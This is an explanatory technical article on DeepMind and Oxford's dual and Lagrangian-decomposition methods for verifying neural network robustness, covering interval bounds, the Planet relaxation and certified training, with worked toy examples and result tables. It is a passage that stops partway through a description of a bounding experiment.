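# DeepMind's Dual and Lagrangian Methods for Neural Network Verification

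## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network satisfies a specification, which is a stated relation between inputs and outputs that must hold for every input in a given set. For an image classifier, the usual specification is that the label stays the same when each pixel changes by at most a small amount. A neural network is a function made of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to every resulting number. Training chooses the weights so that the network reproduces a set of examples, but it doesn't guarantee how the network behaves on other inputs.

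Between 2018 and 2021, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and later at the University of Oxford developed verification methods based on duality, a part of optimization theory. Duality replaces a hard minimization problem with an easier problem, and every candidate answer to the easier problem gives a lower bound on the original minimum.

### Why attacks overstate robustness

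Engineers normally judge a network by its accuracy on examples held back from training. This measures average performance, and a network can score well even if small, carefully chosen changes to an image change its answer. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) includes a picture of a sloth that a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. The same classifier labels an altered copy a race car, also with more than 99% confidence, although the two images differ by at most 0.0078 in each pixel.

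An attack on a neural network is an algorithm that searches for an allowed change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. If the search fails, such a change may still exist. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* that finding the worst perturbation is itself a hard computational problem, and that an attack may find only changes far less damaging than the worst one. Kohli and colleagues report that many models that looked robust under weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones. The share of test images that an attack breaks is therefore only a lower limit on the share that some allowed change could break. A verifier provides an upper limit, called the verified error, which covers every allowed change, including those that only future attacks would find.

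### The problem, layer by layer

Suppose a classifier computes one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. For each wrong label, the margin y is the true label's score minus the wrong label's score. The wrong label cannot overtake the true one as long as y is at least 0, so the specification holds if the smallest y over all allowed inputs is at least 0. A classifier with ten labels has nine such margins for each image, and a verifier can treat each one separately.

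Dvijotham and colleagues write the problem with a separate variable for every intermediate value in the network. They maximize the violation, which is −y. Turned round into a minimization, the problem reads:

```
minimize    y = c·hₙ + d
subject to  h₀ lies in S
            zₖ = Wₖhₖ + bₖ        for k = 0, …, n−1
            hₖ₊₁ = σₖ(zₖ)         for k = 0, …, n−1
```

Here S is the set of allowed inputs, Wₖ and bₖ are the weights and constants of layer k, σₖ is its activation function, and c and d define the margin in terms of the final scores. For pixel changes, S is a box in which every coordinate stays within the perturbation radius ε of its value in the original image. Other sets also work if linear functions are easy to optimize over them, such as the set of images in which at most a fixed number of pixels change.

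The matrix equations are linear, so the difficulty comes from the activation functions. The most common one is the ReLU, max(0, t), which passes a positive number unchanged and blocks a negative one by returning 0. Once we fix which ReLUs pass and which block, the network becomes a linear function, and a linear program can find its lowest margin. But N ReLUs have up to 2^N such combinations, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

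No known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Dvijotham and colleagues argue that the minimization is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer of sigmoids (smooth S-shaped activations), because it belongs to a class of problems already known to be NP-hard. Once a violating input is found, running the network once confirms it, but there is no known check of comparable length to confirm that no violating input exists.

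### A network small enough to solve by hand

A toy network makes the differences between verifiers concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and two hidden neurons. The first neuron receives p = x1 + x2 and outputs r = ReLU(p). The second receives q = x1 − x2 and outputs s = ReLU(q). The margin is

y = 2.5 − r − s = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

Two ReLUs give four cases. If both pass, r + s = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only the first passes, r + s = x1 + x2, and if only the second passes, r + s = x1 − x2; both are also at most 2. If neither passes, r + s = 0. The largest possible sum is therefore 2, which the network reaches at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, for example. The true minimum of y is 0.5, so the specification "y is at least 0" is true.

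An attack on the same network can give a misleading result. A search that starts at x1 = −0.5, x2 = 0 and follows the slope of y downhill never moves, because both neurons receive −0.5 and output 0, so y is flat there at 2.5. Lowering the constant from 2.5 to 1.5 drops the true minimum to −0.5 and makes the specification false, but this attack still reports a margin of 1.5.

### Complete verifiers in 2018

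A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. It is complete if it is sound and, given enough time, proves or refutes every specification. An incomplete verifier is also sound, but it may return "unknown" for a true specification. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, survey methods that are all sound, and observe that some use approximation to run faster, which makes them incomplete.

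The early complete verifiers came largely from the formal-methods community, which had long used SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers to check software and hardware. An SMT solver decides whether any assignment of values satisfies a logical combination of arithmetic constraints. To verify a network, the solver searches for an allowed input that violates the specification. If it proves that none exists, the specification holds.

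Reluplex adapts this idea to ReLUs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and runs the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, while temporarily allowing the two values to be inconsistent with the ReLU. It repairs these inconsistencies one by one, and splits a ReLU into a passing case and a blocking case only when necessary. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, such as that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network had 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

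*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presents a solver named Planet. A logic solver tentatively sets ReLUs to pass or block, one neuron at a time, and a linear program checks whether a violating input is still possible under the settings so far. If not, the solver discards every completion of those settings at once. It also looks for the few neurons whose settings caused the conflict, so that it can rule out other combinations that include the same settings.

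Two further approaches use optimization software. Mixed-integer programming adds a variable that must be 0 or 1 for each ambiguous ReLU (one whose input can take either sign) and passes the problem to a general-purpose solver. Branch and bound splits an undecided problem into cases and bounds each case until all are decided. Dvijotham and colleagues credit both with strong results on smaller networks but describe scaling them up as an open challenge. They add that these methods, like the SMT solvers, depend heavily on activations made of straight pieces, which excludes sigmoids. These methods do give a definite answer if the computation finishes in time.

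### Incomplete verifiers, and two failed proofs

Incomplete verifiers replace the exact minimum with a lower bound that is easier to compute. If the bound is at least 0, the property is proved. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive. Tighter bounds, meaning those closer to the true minimum, let a verifier prove more properties.

Interval bound propagation is the cheapest. It carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it takes the lower limit of each term with a positive weight and the upper limit of each term with a negative weight. In the toy network this gives p and q the range [−2, 2], so r and s lie in [0, 2], and

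y ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5.

The calculation fails to prove this true specification because it treats r and s as unrelated, although r = 2 requires x2 = 1 and s = 2 requires x2 = −1. In a deep network such errors compound from layer to layer, but the method takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

The Planet relaxation is the linear program inside Ehlers's solver, and other verifiers use it by itself. For a ReLU with input p between limits l < 0 and u > 0, Ehlers replaces the equation r = max(0, p) with three inequalities:

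r ≥ 0, r ≥ p, and r ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l).

Together they enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the bent graph of the ReLU between l and u. The limits l and u are the neuron's intermediate bounds, and interval arithmetic can supply them. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper edge becomes r ≤ p/2 + 1, and likewise s ≤ q/2 + 1. Adding the two gives

r + s ≤ (p + q)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3,

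so y ≥ −0.5. The linear program cannot do better, because the point x1 = 1, x2 = 0, r = s = 1.5 satisfies all its constraints. At that point the real neurons both output 1. The triangle allows each of them an extra 0.5, and the relaxation lets both take the excess simultaneously.

This bound is a full unit better than the one from interval arithmetic, but it is still not a proof. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) notes that the Planet relaxation is also tighter than the one inside Reluplex. However, it requires solving a linear program with variables for every neuron. To tighten the intermediate bounds as well, Ehlers solves two more linear programs per neuron, for its lowest and highest values, and can then repeat the round with the improved triangles. This quickly becomes too slow on a large image classifier.

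Bound propagation avoids the solver. It gives each neuron one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound, then substitutes these backwards from the output until only the inputs remain. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's method and the verifier CROWN both work in this way. In the toy network the substitution runs

y ≥ 2.5 − (p/2 + 1) − (q/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x1 ≥ −0.5,

the same value as the linear program. The two agree here because y falls as r and s rise, so only the upper edges of the triangles matter. In deeper networks both lower edges can matter too, and committing to a single lower line per neuron can then make the result looser than the Planet bound.

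Semidefinite programming instead uses more computation to get tighter bounds. It optimizes over a matrix with an entry for each pair of variables, which can capture how two neurons vary together, information that the triangle relaxation discards. However, the matrix grows with the square of the number of variables, and the version available to Dvijotham and colleagues handled only networks with a single hidden layer. Their own method uses multipliers to penalize constraint violations. On ReLU networks, its best possible bound equals the Planet bound, and it can approach that bound without a linear-programming solver.

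### The team and its programme

DeepMind researchers wrote the 2018 papers, with Krishnamurthy (Dj) Dvijotham as first author and Pushmeet Kohli as head of the team. The later papers on Lagrangian decomposition came mainly from Rudy Bunel, Alessandro De Palma, Alban Desmaison, Philip Torr and M. Pawan Kumar at Oxford, with Dvijotham and Kohli as DeepMind co-authors. In a March 2019 post, Kohli and colleagues divided the team's programme into three parts: searching for failures efficiently, training networks to meet specifications, and proving that they do. They report that adversarial search can find some failures of reinforcement-learning agents (systems trained by trial and error) in minutes rather than days. To train networks to meet specifications, they used interval bound propagation and lowered the provable error rate on two standard image collections below the previous best. The dual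 method is used to prove that networks meet specifications, and they describe it as "sound but incomplete".

Several members have since turned to other work. In *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, Gowal and Kohli (2023) announced a watermark for synthetic images. They led the project, and Bunel contributed to it. Dvijotham left to found an AI security team at the software company ServiceNow and now leads work on secure AI agents at Google DeepMind, according to *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*, his profile at the research mentoring programme MATS.

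"You can only verify what you can specify," Kohli said in a June 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*. He saw no fundamental barrier to solving the hard search problems in verification, and called specifying what to verify the more critical question. A limit on pixel changes is easy to write as an equation, but the concept of a car is not. Kohli gave the example of a person who hears that a car has four wheels and then mistakes a child's scooter for a car. People correct such mistakes through concepts they share, and he thought it was an open question whether a machine would share them.

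## The 2018 Lagrangian bound and training with a learned verifier

Dvijotham and colleagues bound the margin y with a Lagrangian relaxation. They remove the equations that relate the network's internal values and add a penalty to the margin for each equation the values violate. The resulting problem is easy to minimize, and its minimum is a lower bound on y.

### The bound and why it is always valid

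For each layer k, the method attaches a vector of multipliers μₖ to the linear equation zₖ = Wₖhₖ + bₖ and a vector λₖ to the activation equation hₖ₊₁ = σₖ(zₖ). Each vector has one number per neuron, which can be positive or negative. Adding the charges to the margin gives

```
L = c·hₙ + d + Σₖ μₖ·(zₖ − Wₖhₖ − bₖ) + Σₖ λₖ·(hₖ₊₁ − σₖ(zₖ))
```

The method then minimizes L without enforcing the equations. It still requires the input h₀ to lie in S and every other value to lie between its intermediate bounds.

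The result is a lower bound for any choice of multipliers, although a bad choice makes it loose. When the network runs on an allowed input, the resulting values satisfy every equation, so every bracket is 0 and L equals y. The relaxed problem minimizes L over everything within the intermediate bounds, which includes these values and many combinations that the network can never produce. The minimum of L is therefore at most the true minimum of y. This property is known as weak duality.

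Without the equations, each variable can move independently of the others, so the problem splits into small pieces:

```
input:          minimize  −(W₀ᵀμ₀)·h₀          over h₀ in S
hidden layers:  minimize  (λₖ₋₁ − Wₖᵀμₖ)·hₖ    over the limits of hₖ, k = 1, …, n−1
last layer:     minimize  (c + λₙ₋₁)·hₙ        over the limits of hₙ
each neuron:    minimize  μt − λσ(t)           over l ≤ t ≤ u
```

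Here Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged, and t is the input of a single neuron with limits l and u. The bound is the sum of these minima plus the constant d − Σₖ μₖ·bₖ. The pieces for the hidden and last layers are linear, so the rule interval arithmetic uses for weighted sums solves them. The same rule solves the input piece when S is a box.

Each neuron piece involves one number. For a ReLU, μt − λ·max(0, t) consists of two straight segments that meet at 0, so its minimum is at t = l, 0 or u. The method computes the corresponding values μl, 0 and (μ − λ)u and keeps the smallest. If the ReLU is not ambiguous, the minimum is at l or u.

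With only slightly more work, the method also handles networks with smooth activations, which are awkward for SMT solvers and mixed-integer programs. For a sigmoid, the slope of μt − λσ(t) is zero where σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) = μ/λ. If μ/λ is positive and at most 1/4, the solutions are σ(t) = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))/2. Otherwise there are none. The candidates are therefore l, u and at most two points between them. For tanh, the interior candidates satisfy tanh(t) = ±√(1 − μ/λ). For an activation without such a formula, the method can divide the interval from l to u into short pieces and bound the expression on each one.

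### The toy network and the search for good multipliers

In the toy network, y = 2.5 − r − s, and L is

```
L = 2.5 − r − s + μ₁(p − x1 − x2) + μ₂(q − x1 + x2)
                + λ₁(r − ReLU(p)) + λ₂(s − ReLU(q))
```

If all multipliers are zero, only 2.5 − r − s remains. Its minimum over r and s in [0, 2] is −1.5, the interval bound. Zero multipliers give the interval bound in every network because they remove all connections between the layers except the limits.

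With λ = (1, 1) and μ = (1/2, 1/2), the terms in r and s cancel. Each neuron contributes the minimum of t/2 − ReLU(t) over [−2, 2]. The three candidates give −1, 0 and −1, so this minimum is −1. The input terms add up to −x1, whose minimum is also −1. The bound is 2.5 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −0.5.

A computer finds such multipliers by subgradient steps, which move each multiplier in proportion to the amount by which its equation fails at the current minimum. Suppose we start from λ = (1, 1) and μ = (0, 0), where the bound is still −1.5. The neuron pieces are minimized at p = q = 2, and the input does not affect L, so we can set x1 = x2 = 0. Both linear equations then fail by 2, and a step of size 1/4 raises each μ to 1/2. A step of size 1/2 would overshoot to μ = (1, 1), giving a bound of −3.5, which is valid but worse than the one from interval arithmetic.

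The bound is a concave function of the multipliers, so any local maximum the search finds is also the global maximum. The method is also anytime, meaning that a user can stop after any step and keep the best bound so far. Dvijotham and colleagues suggest tightening the intermediate bounds with the same procedure, treating each neuron's value as the quantity to bound, and then rerunning the final calculation.

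The best multipliers give exactly the Planet bound. The three candidates for a ReLU, l, 0 and u, correspond to the corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) of Ehlers's triangle. All three corners lie on the ReLU's graph, and a linear expression over a triangle has its minimum at a corner, so minimizing over the graph gives the same number as minimizing over the triangle for any multipliers. Replacing the ReLUs with triangles makes the problem a linear program, and the best dual bound of a linear program equals its optimum. In the toy network the Planet bound is −0.5, so no choice of multipliers can prove the specification.

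Wong and Kolter's method starts from the same linear program, but its multipliers must satisfy constraints. Wong and Kolter remove these constraints by rewriting the calculation as a backward pass through the network, which makes the search for the best bound nonconvex. DeepMind's version uses unconstrained multipliers, and the search stays convex.

### What the experiments measured

Dvijotham and colleagues concentrated on sigmoid and tanh networks, because on ReLU networks their method would only have reproduced the Planet bound. They used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The verifier had 300 seconds for each pair of test image and wrong label. For small perturbations, up to about 2 units on the 0–255 pixel scale, the verified error nearly matched the share of images that an attack made the network misclassify.

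The comparison method was a semidefinite program by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang. It gave a non-trivial bound only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden neurons. The comparison was uneven because the program was counted as a failure on every network with more than one hidden layer.

Dvijotham and colleagues also verified networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which the network learns from training images altered by an attack. They believed this produced the first non-trivial verified bounds on CIFAR-10, although they described the quality of the network as "rather poor". Raghunathan's group and Wong and Kolter had stronger results for much larger perturbations, of about 26 pixel units on MNIST, but on networks they had trained specifically to make their own bounds tight.

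The paper also bounds how often input changes of up to 3% can switch a prediction about whether a GitHub repository will reach 40 commits within 250 days, and how far an attacker with a fixed budget for changing two images of digits can push the sum of the predicted digits from the true sum. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, it proves that a simple iteration finds the exact worst case when the Euclidean length of the input change is limited to a small enough ε. It also proves that, for any ε, a semidefinite program for these networks is off by at most a constant times ε³.

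### A second network that predicts the multipliers

Training visits every image many times, so a search of 300 seconds per problem would be too slow. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) use a separate neural network, the verifier, to predict the multipliers instead of searching for them. Its inputs are the true label and the internal values that the predictor, an ordinary classifier, computes on the unaltered image. The method inserts the predicted multipliers into the closed-form bound.

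Weak duality guarantees that the bound holds for any multipliers the second network outputs, so it is safe to use the network's predictions. An approximate prediction would not be enough if the multipliers had to satisfy constraints exactly, as in Wong and Kolter's dual, or had to be optimal.

Both networks train on one loss, which has the form

(1 − κ) × (classification loss) + κ × (penalty for a low bound).

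Each training step adjusts the verifier's weights to raise the bound. It also adjusts the predictor's weights so that the predictor classifies correctly and a high bound is possible. A coefficient κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the predictor's two objectives. The perturbation radius grows from 0 to its full value during the first half of training.

The table gives error rates on the test images, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The attack column gives the share of images that the network misclassifies under a strong attack.

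| Data and radius | Training method | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Verified error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.77% | 52.94% | 100% |
| | Adversarial | 0.60% | 4.66% | 100% |
| | Wong and Kolter | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| | Predictor and verifier | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Ordinary | 6.57% | 87.45% | 100% |
| | Adversarial | 7.04% | 23.63% | 100% |
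| | Wong and Kolter | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
| | Predictor and verifier | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Ordinary | 26.27% | 99.99% | 100% |
| | Adversarial | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |
| | Predictor and verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

A verified error of 100% means that the verifier did not prove robustness for any image, but attacks may still mostly fail. The adversarially trained SVHN network, for example, has a verified error of 100% but withstands the attack on more than three quarters of the images. The new method gives proofs but greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its error on unaltered images is almost twice that of ordinary training.

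The new method also trained networks faster. Wong and Kolter needed five hours to train their MNIST network. The new method matched their result in 6 minutes and reached its own best result in 20. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues estimated the speed-up at roughly 25-fold after allowing for their somewhat better graphics processor.

### The verifier that always outputs zero

The same paper compares several verifier designs, including a fixed one that outputs zero for every multiplier. As in the toy network, this reduces the dual bound to interval bound propagation. On MNIST, the zero verifier reached a verified error of 5.00%, compared with 4.44% for the best learned verifier. Interval bound propagation alone was therefore enough to improve on Wong and Kolter's 5.82%.

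The gap on CIFAR-10 was also small, at 72.21% against 70.79%. Both figures are lower than the 73.33% in the table because this comparison sets κ to 1, which drops the classification loss. The CIFAR-10 network in the table used κ = 0.5 and made fewer ordinary errors. The learned multipliers helped most on SVHN, where they cut the verified error from 45.92% to 41.52% and the ordinary error from 24.80% to 16.59%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, most of the benefit came from training against a bound, even a very loose one.

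A change to the toy network shows how this is possible. Interval arithmetic fails on the original network because x2 pushes the two neurons in opposite directions. Suppose training sets the weights on x2 to zero, so that both neurons receive x1. The margin becomes 2.5 − 2·ReLU(x1), and its true minimum is still 0.5. Since r and s now lie in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5, which is exact and proves the specification. However, the network can no longer respond to x2, and in a real classifier such losses reduce ordinary accuracy.

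Within months, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) dropped the learned verifier and trained with intervals alone in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They state that tighter relaxations, including their own dual, are not necessary for tight verified bounds. Their method computes the worst score each label could get within the interval limits and applies the usual classification loss to those scores. It starts with ordinary training and gradually increases both the perturbation radius and the weight of the worst-case loss. It also merges the last linear layer with the margin, which avoids one round of interval error.

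This lowered the best verified error on MNIST from 3.67% to 2.23% at radius 0.1, and from 19.32% to 8.05% at radius 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the best verified error fell from 78.22% to 67.96% at radius 8/255, but an improved version of Wong and Kolter's method still did better at the smaller radius of 2/255. One pass through the MNIST data took 3.5 seconds for a small network, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and 2 minutes for Wong and Kolter's method.

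These figures do not isolate the effect of the bound, because Gowal and colleagues also used larger networks and computed the final errors with an exact mixed-integer solver. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, interval bounds alone gave a verified error of 68.44%, within half a percentage point of the solver's figure, because training had adapted the networks to the loose bound, as in the toy example.

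Interval training also scaled to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The verified error at radius 1/255 was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. The ordinary error rose from 48.84% to 84.04%.

### Certified training up to 2026

Training for provable robustness, usually called certified training, still relies on interval bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations for the success of interval bounds. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations make the training loss discontinuous and harder to minimize. Mao and colleagues showed that interval training produces networks in which interval bounds stay tight from layer to layer, while training with other relaxations does not.

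The main later improvement was to rely on the intervals less. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, a group that included Dvijotham, Stanforth and Kumar, combine two estimates of the worst-case loss. An attack gives an estimate that is too low, and interval arithmetic gives one that is too high. Their simplest version, MTL-IBP, trains on

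α × (interval loss) + (1 − α) × (attack loss).

Setting α = 1 gives interval training, and α = 0 gives adversarial training. The best α on CIFAR-10 was below 0.01 at radius 2/255 and about 0.5 at 8/255. Intervals alone can prove much less about a network trained with a small α, so the final proofs come from branch and bound.

De Palma and colleagues tested whether the best α is the one that brings the mixture closest to the true worst-case loss, which they estimated with 15 seconds of branch and bound per margin. At 2/255 the best networks came from mixtures that exceeded the estimate, and at 8/255 from mixtures that fell below it. As in the 2018 ablation, a more accurate bound during training did not reliably produce a better network.

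In 2026, researchers added teacher networks to this kind of training. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains a teacher adversarially, then trains a second network to imitate the teacher's internal features while keeping the interval term. He calls the main version CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues train the second network to imitate the teacher's output scores instead. In a matched comparison, they report certified accuracy up to 5.4 percentage points higher than with feature imitation.

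Some of the reported progress came from better tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used the same automated search to find good training settings for several methods. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with the published ones, with accuracies converted to verified errors.

| Training method | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
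| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval training, 2018 | 49.98% | 67.96% |
| MTL-IBP, 2023 | 36.76% | 64.56% |
| CC-Dist, 2026 | 35.57% | 64.95% |
| Interval training, retuned 2026 | 44.01% | 64.65% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned 2026 | 35.46% | 64.73% |

At the small radius, the newer losses are clearly better. At the large radius, verified error has fallen by about three points in eight years, and well-tuned interval training matches the newest methods. SortNet, a network with a specialized architecture, does better at that radius, with a verified error of 59.61%. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers commonly tune on the test images. When they tuned on separate images, every method's results got worse, so the published figures are somewhat optimistic.

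Certified training still greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, De Palma's adversarially trained teacher classifies 78.16% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the certified student classifies 55.13% correctly. On the first 500 test images, however, branch and bound proves 35.8% of the student's answers robust and none of the teacher's.

These proofs take a lot of computing. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the ranking of the best networks unchanged, so they recommend that the field aim for networks that can be verified with little computing. Kaulen has also turned the hard cases into a benchmark for *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). It contains 60 problems from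 six networks trained with MTL-IBP, including some that a leading verifier could not settle even with a long time limit.

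## Lagrangian decomposition and the limits of single-neuron relaxations

Certified training changes a network until a loose bound is good enough. Verifying a fixed network requires a tighter bound. The 2018 dual method can in principle reach the Planet bound, but finding good multipliers may take many steps. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma et al., 2020) keeps the same relaxation but rearranges it to halve the number of multipliers.

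### Splitting the network into groups

The derivation starts from the Planet relaxation, in which Ehlers's triangle replaces each ambiguous ReLU. Bunel and colleagues group each activation layer with the linear layer that follows it. The first linear layer has no activation layer before it, so they group it with the input set S.

Each vector zₖ now appears in two groups, the one that computes it and the one that feeds it into the ReLUs. The method gives each group its own copy, zₖᴬ for the computed value and zₖᴮ for the received value. If we require zₖᴬ = zₖᴮ for every k, the problem is still the Planet relaxation. The method instead drops these equations and charges for any disagreement, using one vector of multipliers ρₖ per layer:

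```
minimize  c·hₙ + d + Σₖ ρₖ·(zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ)
```

This technique is called Lagrangian decomposition or variable splitting, and Guignard and Kim described it in 1987. By weak duality, the minimum is a valid lower bound for any ρ, so the method is anytime. No variable now belongs to two groups, and the problem splits into

```
input:          minimize  −(W₀ᵀρ₀)·h₀              over h₀ in S
hidden layers:  minimize  ρₖ₋₁·zₖ₋₁ − (Wₖᵀρₖ)·hₖ   over the triangles, k = 1, …, n−1
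last layer:     minimize  ρₙ₋₁·zₙ₋₁ + c·hₙ         over the triangles
```

The bound is the sum of these minima plus d − Σₖ ρₖ·bₖ.

As in the 2018 method, the solver handles each neuron separately. For an ambiguous ReLU, it compares the three corners of the triangle, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). For any other ReLU, it compares the two ends of the line.

Deep-learning software already runs the solver's matrix operations quickly. Computing Wₖhₖ + bₖ is part of the network's forward pass, and computing Wₖᵀρₖ is part of the backward pass used in training. The solver can therefore use existing GPU code, including the special routines for convolutional layers, and handle several hundred linear programs at once on one GPU.

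Sigmoids need a little more preparation because the boundary of the smallest convex region around a sigmoid is partly a straight line and partly the curve itself. The solver uses binary search once per neuron to find where the two meet, and each minimization then has a closed form.

In the toy network, p and q have two copies each, and the bound is the minimum of

2.5 − r − s + ρ₁(pᴮ − pᴬ) + ρ₂(qᴮ − qᴬ).

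With ρ = (1/2, 1/2), the minimum of −(pᴬ + qᴬ)/2 = −x1 over the input group is −1. Each neuron also contributes −1, as before, so the bound is −0.5, which is the Planet bound.

### Comparison with the 2018 dual

The best multipliers give the same bound in both methods, because both are duals of the same linear program. Before the search has converged, the bounds can differ widely. To see why, take one hidden neuron with input t, output h and multiplier μ. Let w be its entry in Wᵀμ for the next linear layer, or in −c if the neuron is in the last layer. Its contributions to the two bounds are

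```
2018 dual:      min over t of (μt − λσ(t))  +  min over h of (λ − w)h
decomposition:  min over t of (μt − wσ(t))
```

If we set h = σ(t) in the first line, the terms with λ cancel and the second line remains. The 2018 dual minimizes over t and h separately, so its total is at most that of the second line. The two are equal if λ = w, because the second minimum is then 0.

Bunel and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, the decomposition with ρ = μ is at least as tight as the 2018 dual with μ and any λ. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition for equality, which in the notation used here is λₙ₋₁ = −c for the last layer and λₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀμₖ for the others. The decomposition is thus the 2018 dual with λ determined by μ, a restriction that never excludes the optimum.

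In the toy network, a poor λ makes the bound much looser. With μ = (1/2, 1/2) and λ = (0, 0), the 2018 dual minimizes −r and −s over [0, 2], which gives −2 each. The neuron terms t/2 give −1 each and the input gives −1, so the bound is 2.5 − 4 − 2 − 1 = −4.5, far worse than interval arithmetic. The decomposition gives −0.5 for the same μ because it uses the implied λ = (1, 1).

### Two solvers and a starting point

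The supergradient solver finds the minimizing values for the current ρ, then moves ρ in proportion to the disagreement zᴮ − zᴬ. At ρ = (0, 0) in the toy network, the bound is −1.5 and the minimum for both neurons is at the corner (2, 2), so pᴮ = qᴮ = 2. The expression doesn't depend on x, so every x is a minimizer. If we break the tie at x = (0, 0), then pᴬ = qᴬ = 0, and one step of size 1/4 reaches ρ = (1/2, 1/2) and the optimal bound of −0.5. Breaking the tie at x = (1, 1) would instead lead to ρ = (0, 1/2), where the bound is still −1.5.

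At the optimum, the corners (−2, 0) and (2, 2) tie, so pᴮ can jump between −2 and 2. In the input group, x1 = 1, and taking x2 = 0 gives pᴬ = 1. If the solution for both neurons is (2, 2) again, another step of size 1/4 moves ρ to (3/4, 3/4) and the bound drops to −2. Bunel and colleagues therefore shrink the steps over time and use Adam, a standard training algorithm that adapts the step for each variable.

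The second solver, the proximal method, adds a quadratic penalty ‖zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ‖²/(2ηₖ) for each layer, so the best point can lie inside a triangle instead of at a corner. In the toy network, a quarter of (−2, 0) plus three quarters of (2, 2) is (1, 1.5), which agrees with pᴬ = 1. The new minimization has no closed form, so the solver uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. Working one layer at a time, it minimizes a linear approximation by the same corner check and moves part of the way towards the solution. A formula gives the best distance to move. The solver then adds (zₖᴮ − zₖᴬ)/ηₖ to ρₖ and repeats. Each round takes more computation than a supergradient step, and the user still has to choose η.

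Neither solver has to start from zero. Bound propagation computes multipliers in one backward pass:

```
λₙ₋₁ = −c
ρₖ   = slope × λₖ     (upper line's slope where λₖ > 0, lower line's where λₖ < 0)
λₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀρₖ
```

With these values, the decomposition gives exactly the same bound as propagation, so any improvement from there gives a tighter one. Bunel and colleagues showed this for Wong and Kolter's method, and De Palma and colleagues extended it to CROWN and other propagation methods. In the toy network, λ = (1, 1) and the upper slope is 1/2, so the solver starts at the optimum.

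### The bounding experiment

Bunel and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training at radius 8/255, then computed upper bounds on its margins at radius 12/255. This is the same calculation as computing lower bounds, with the signs reversed. They used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to compute the exact optimum of the Planet relaxation as a reference. They compared three iterative methods, the 2018 dual, the supergradient solver and the proximal solver, and set the number of steps for each so that all three had the same average running time.

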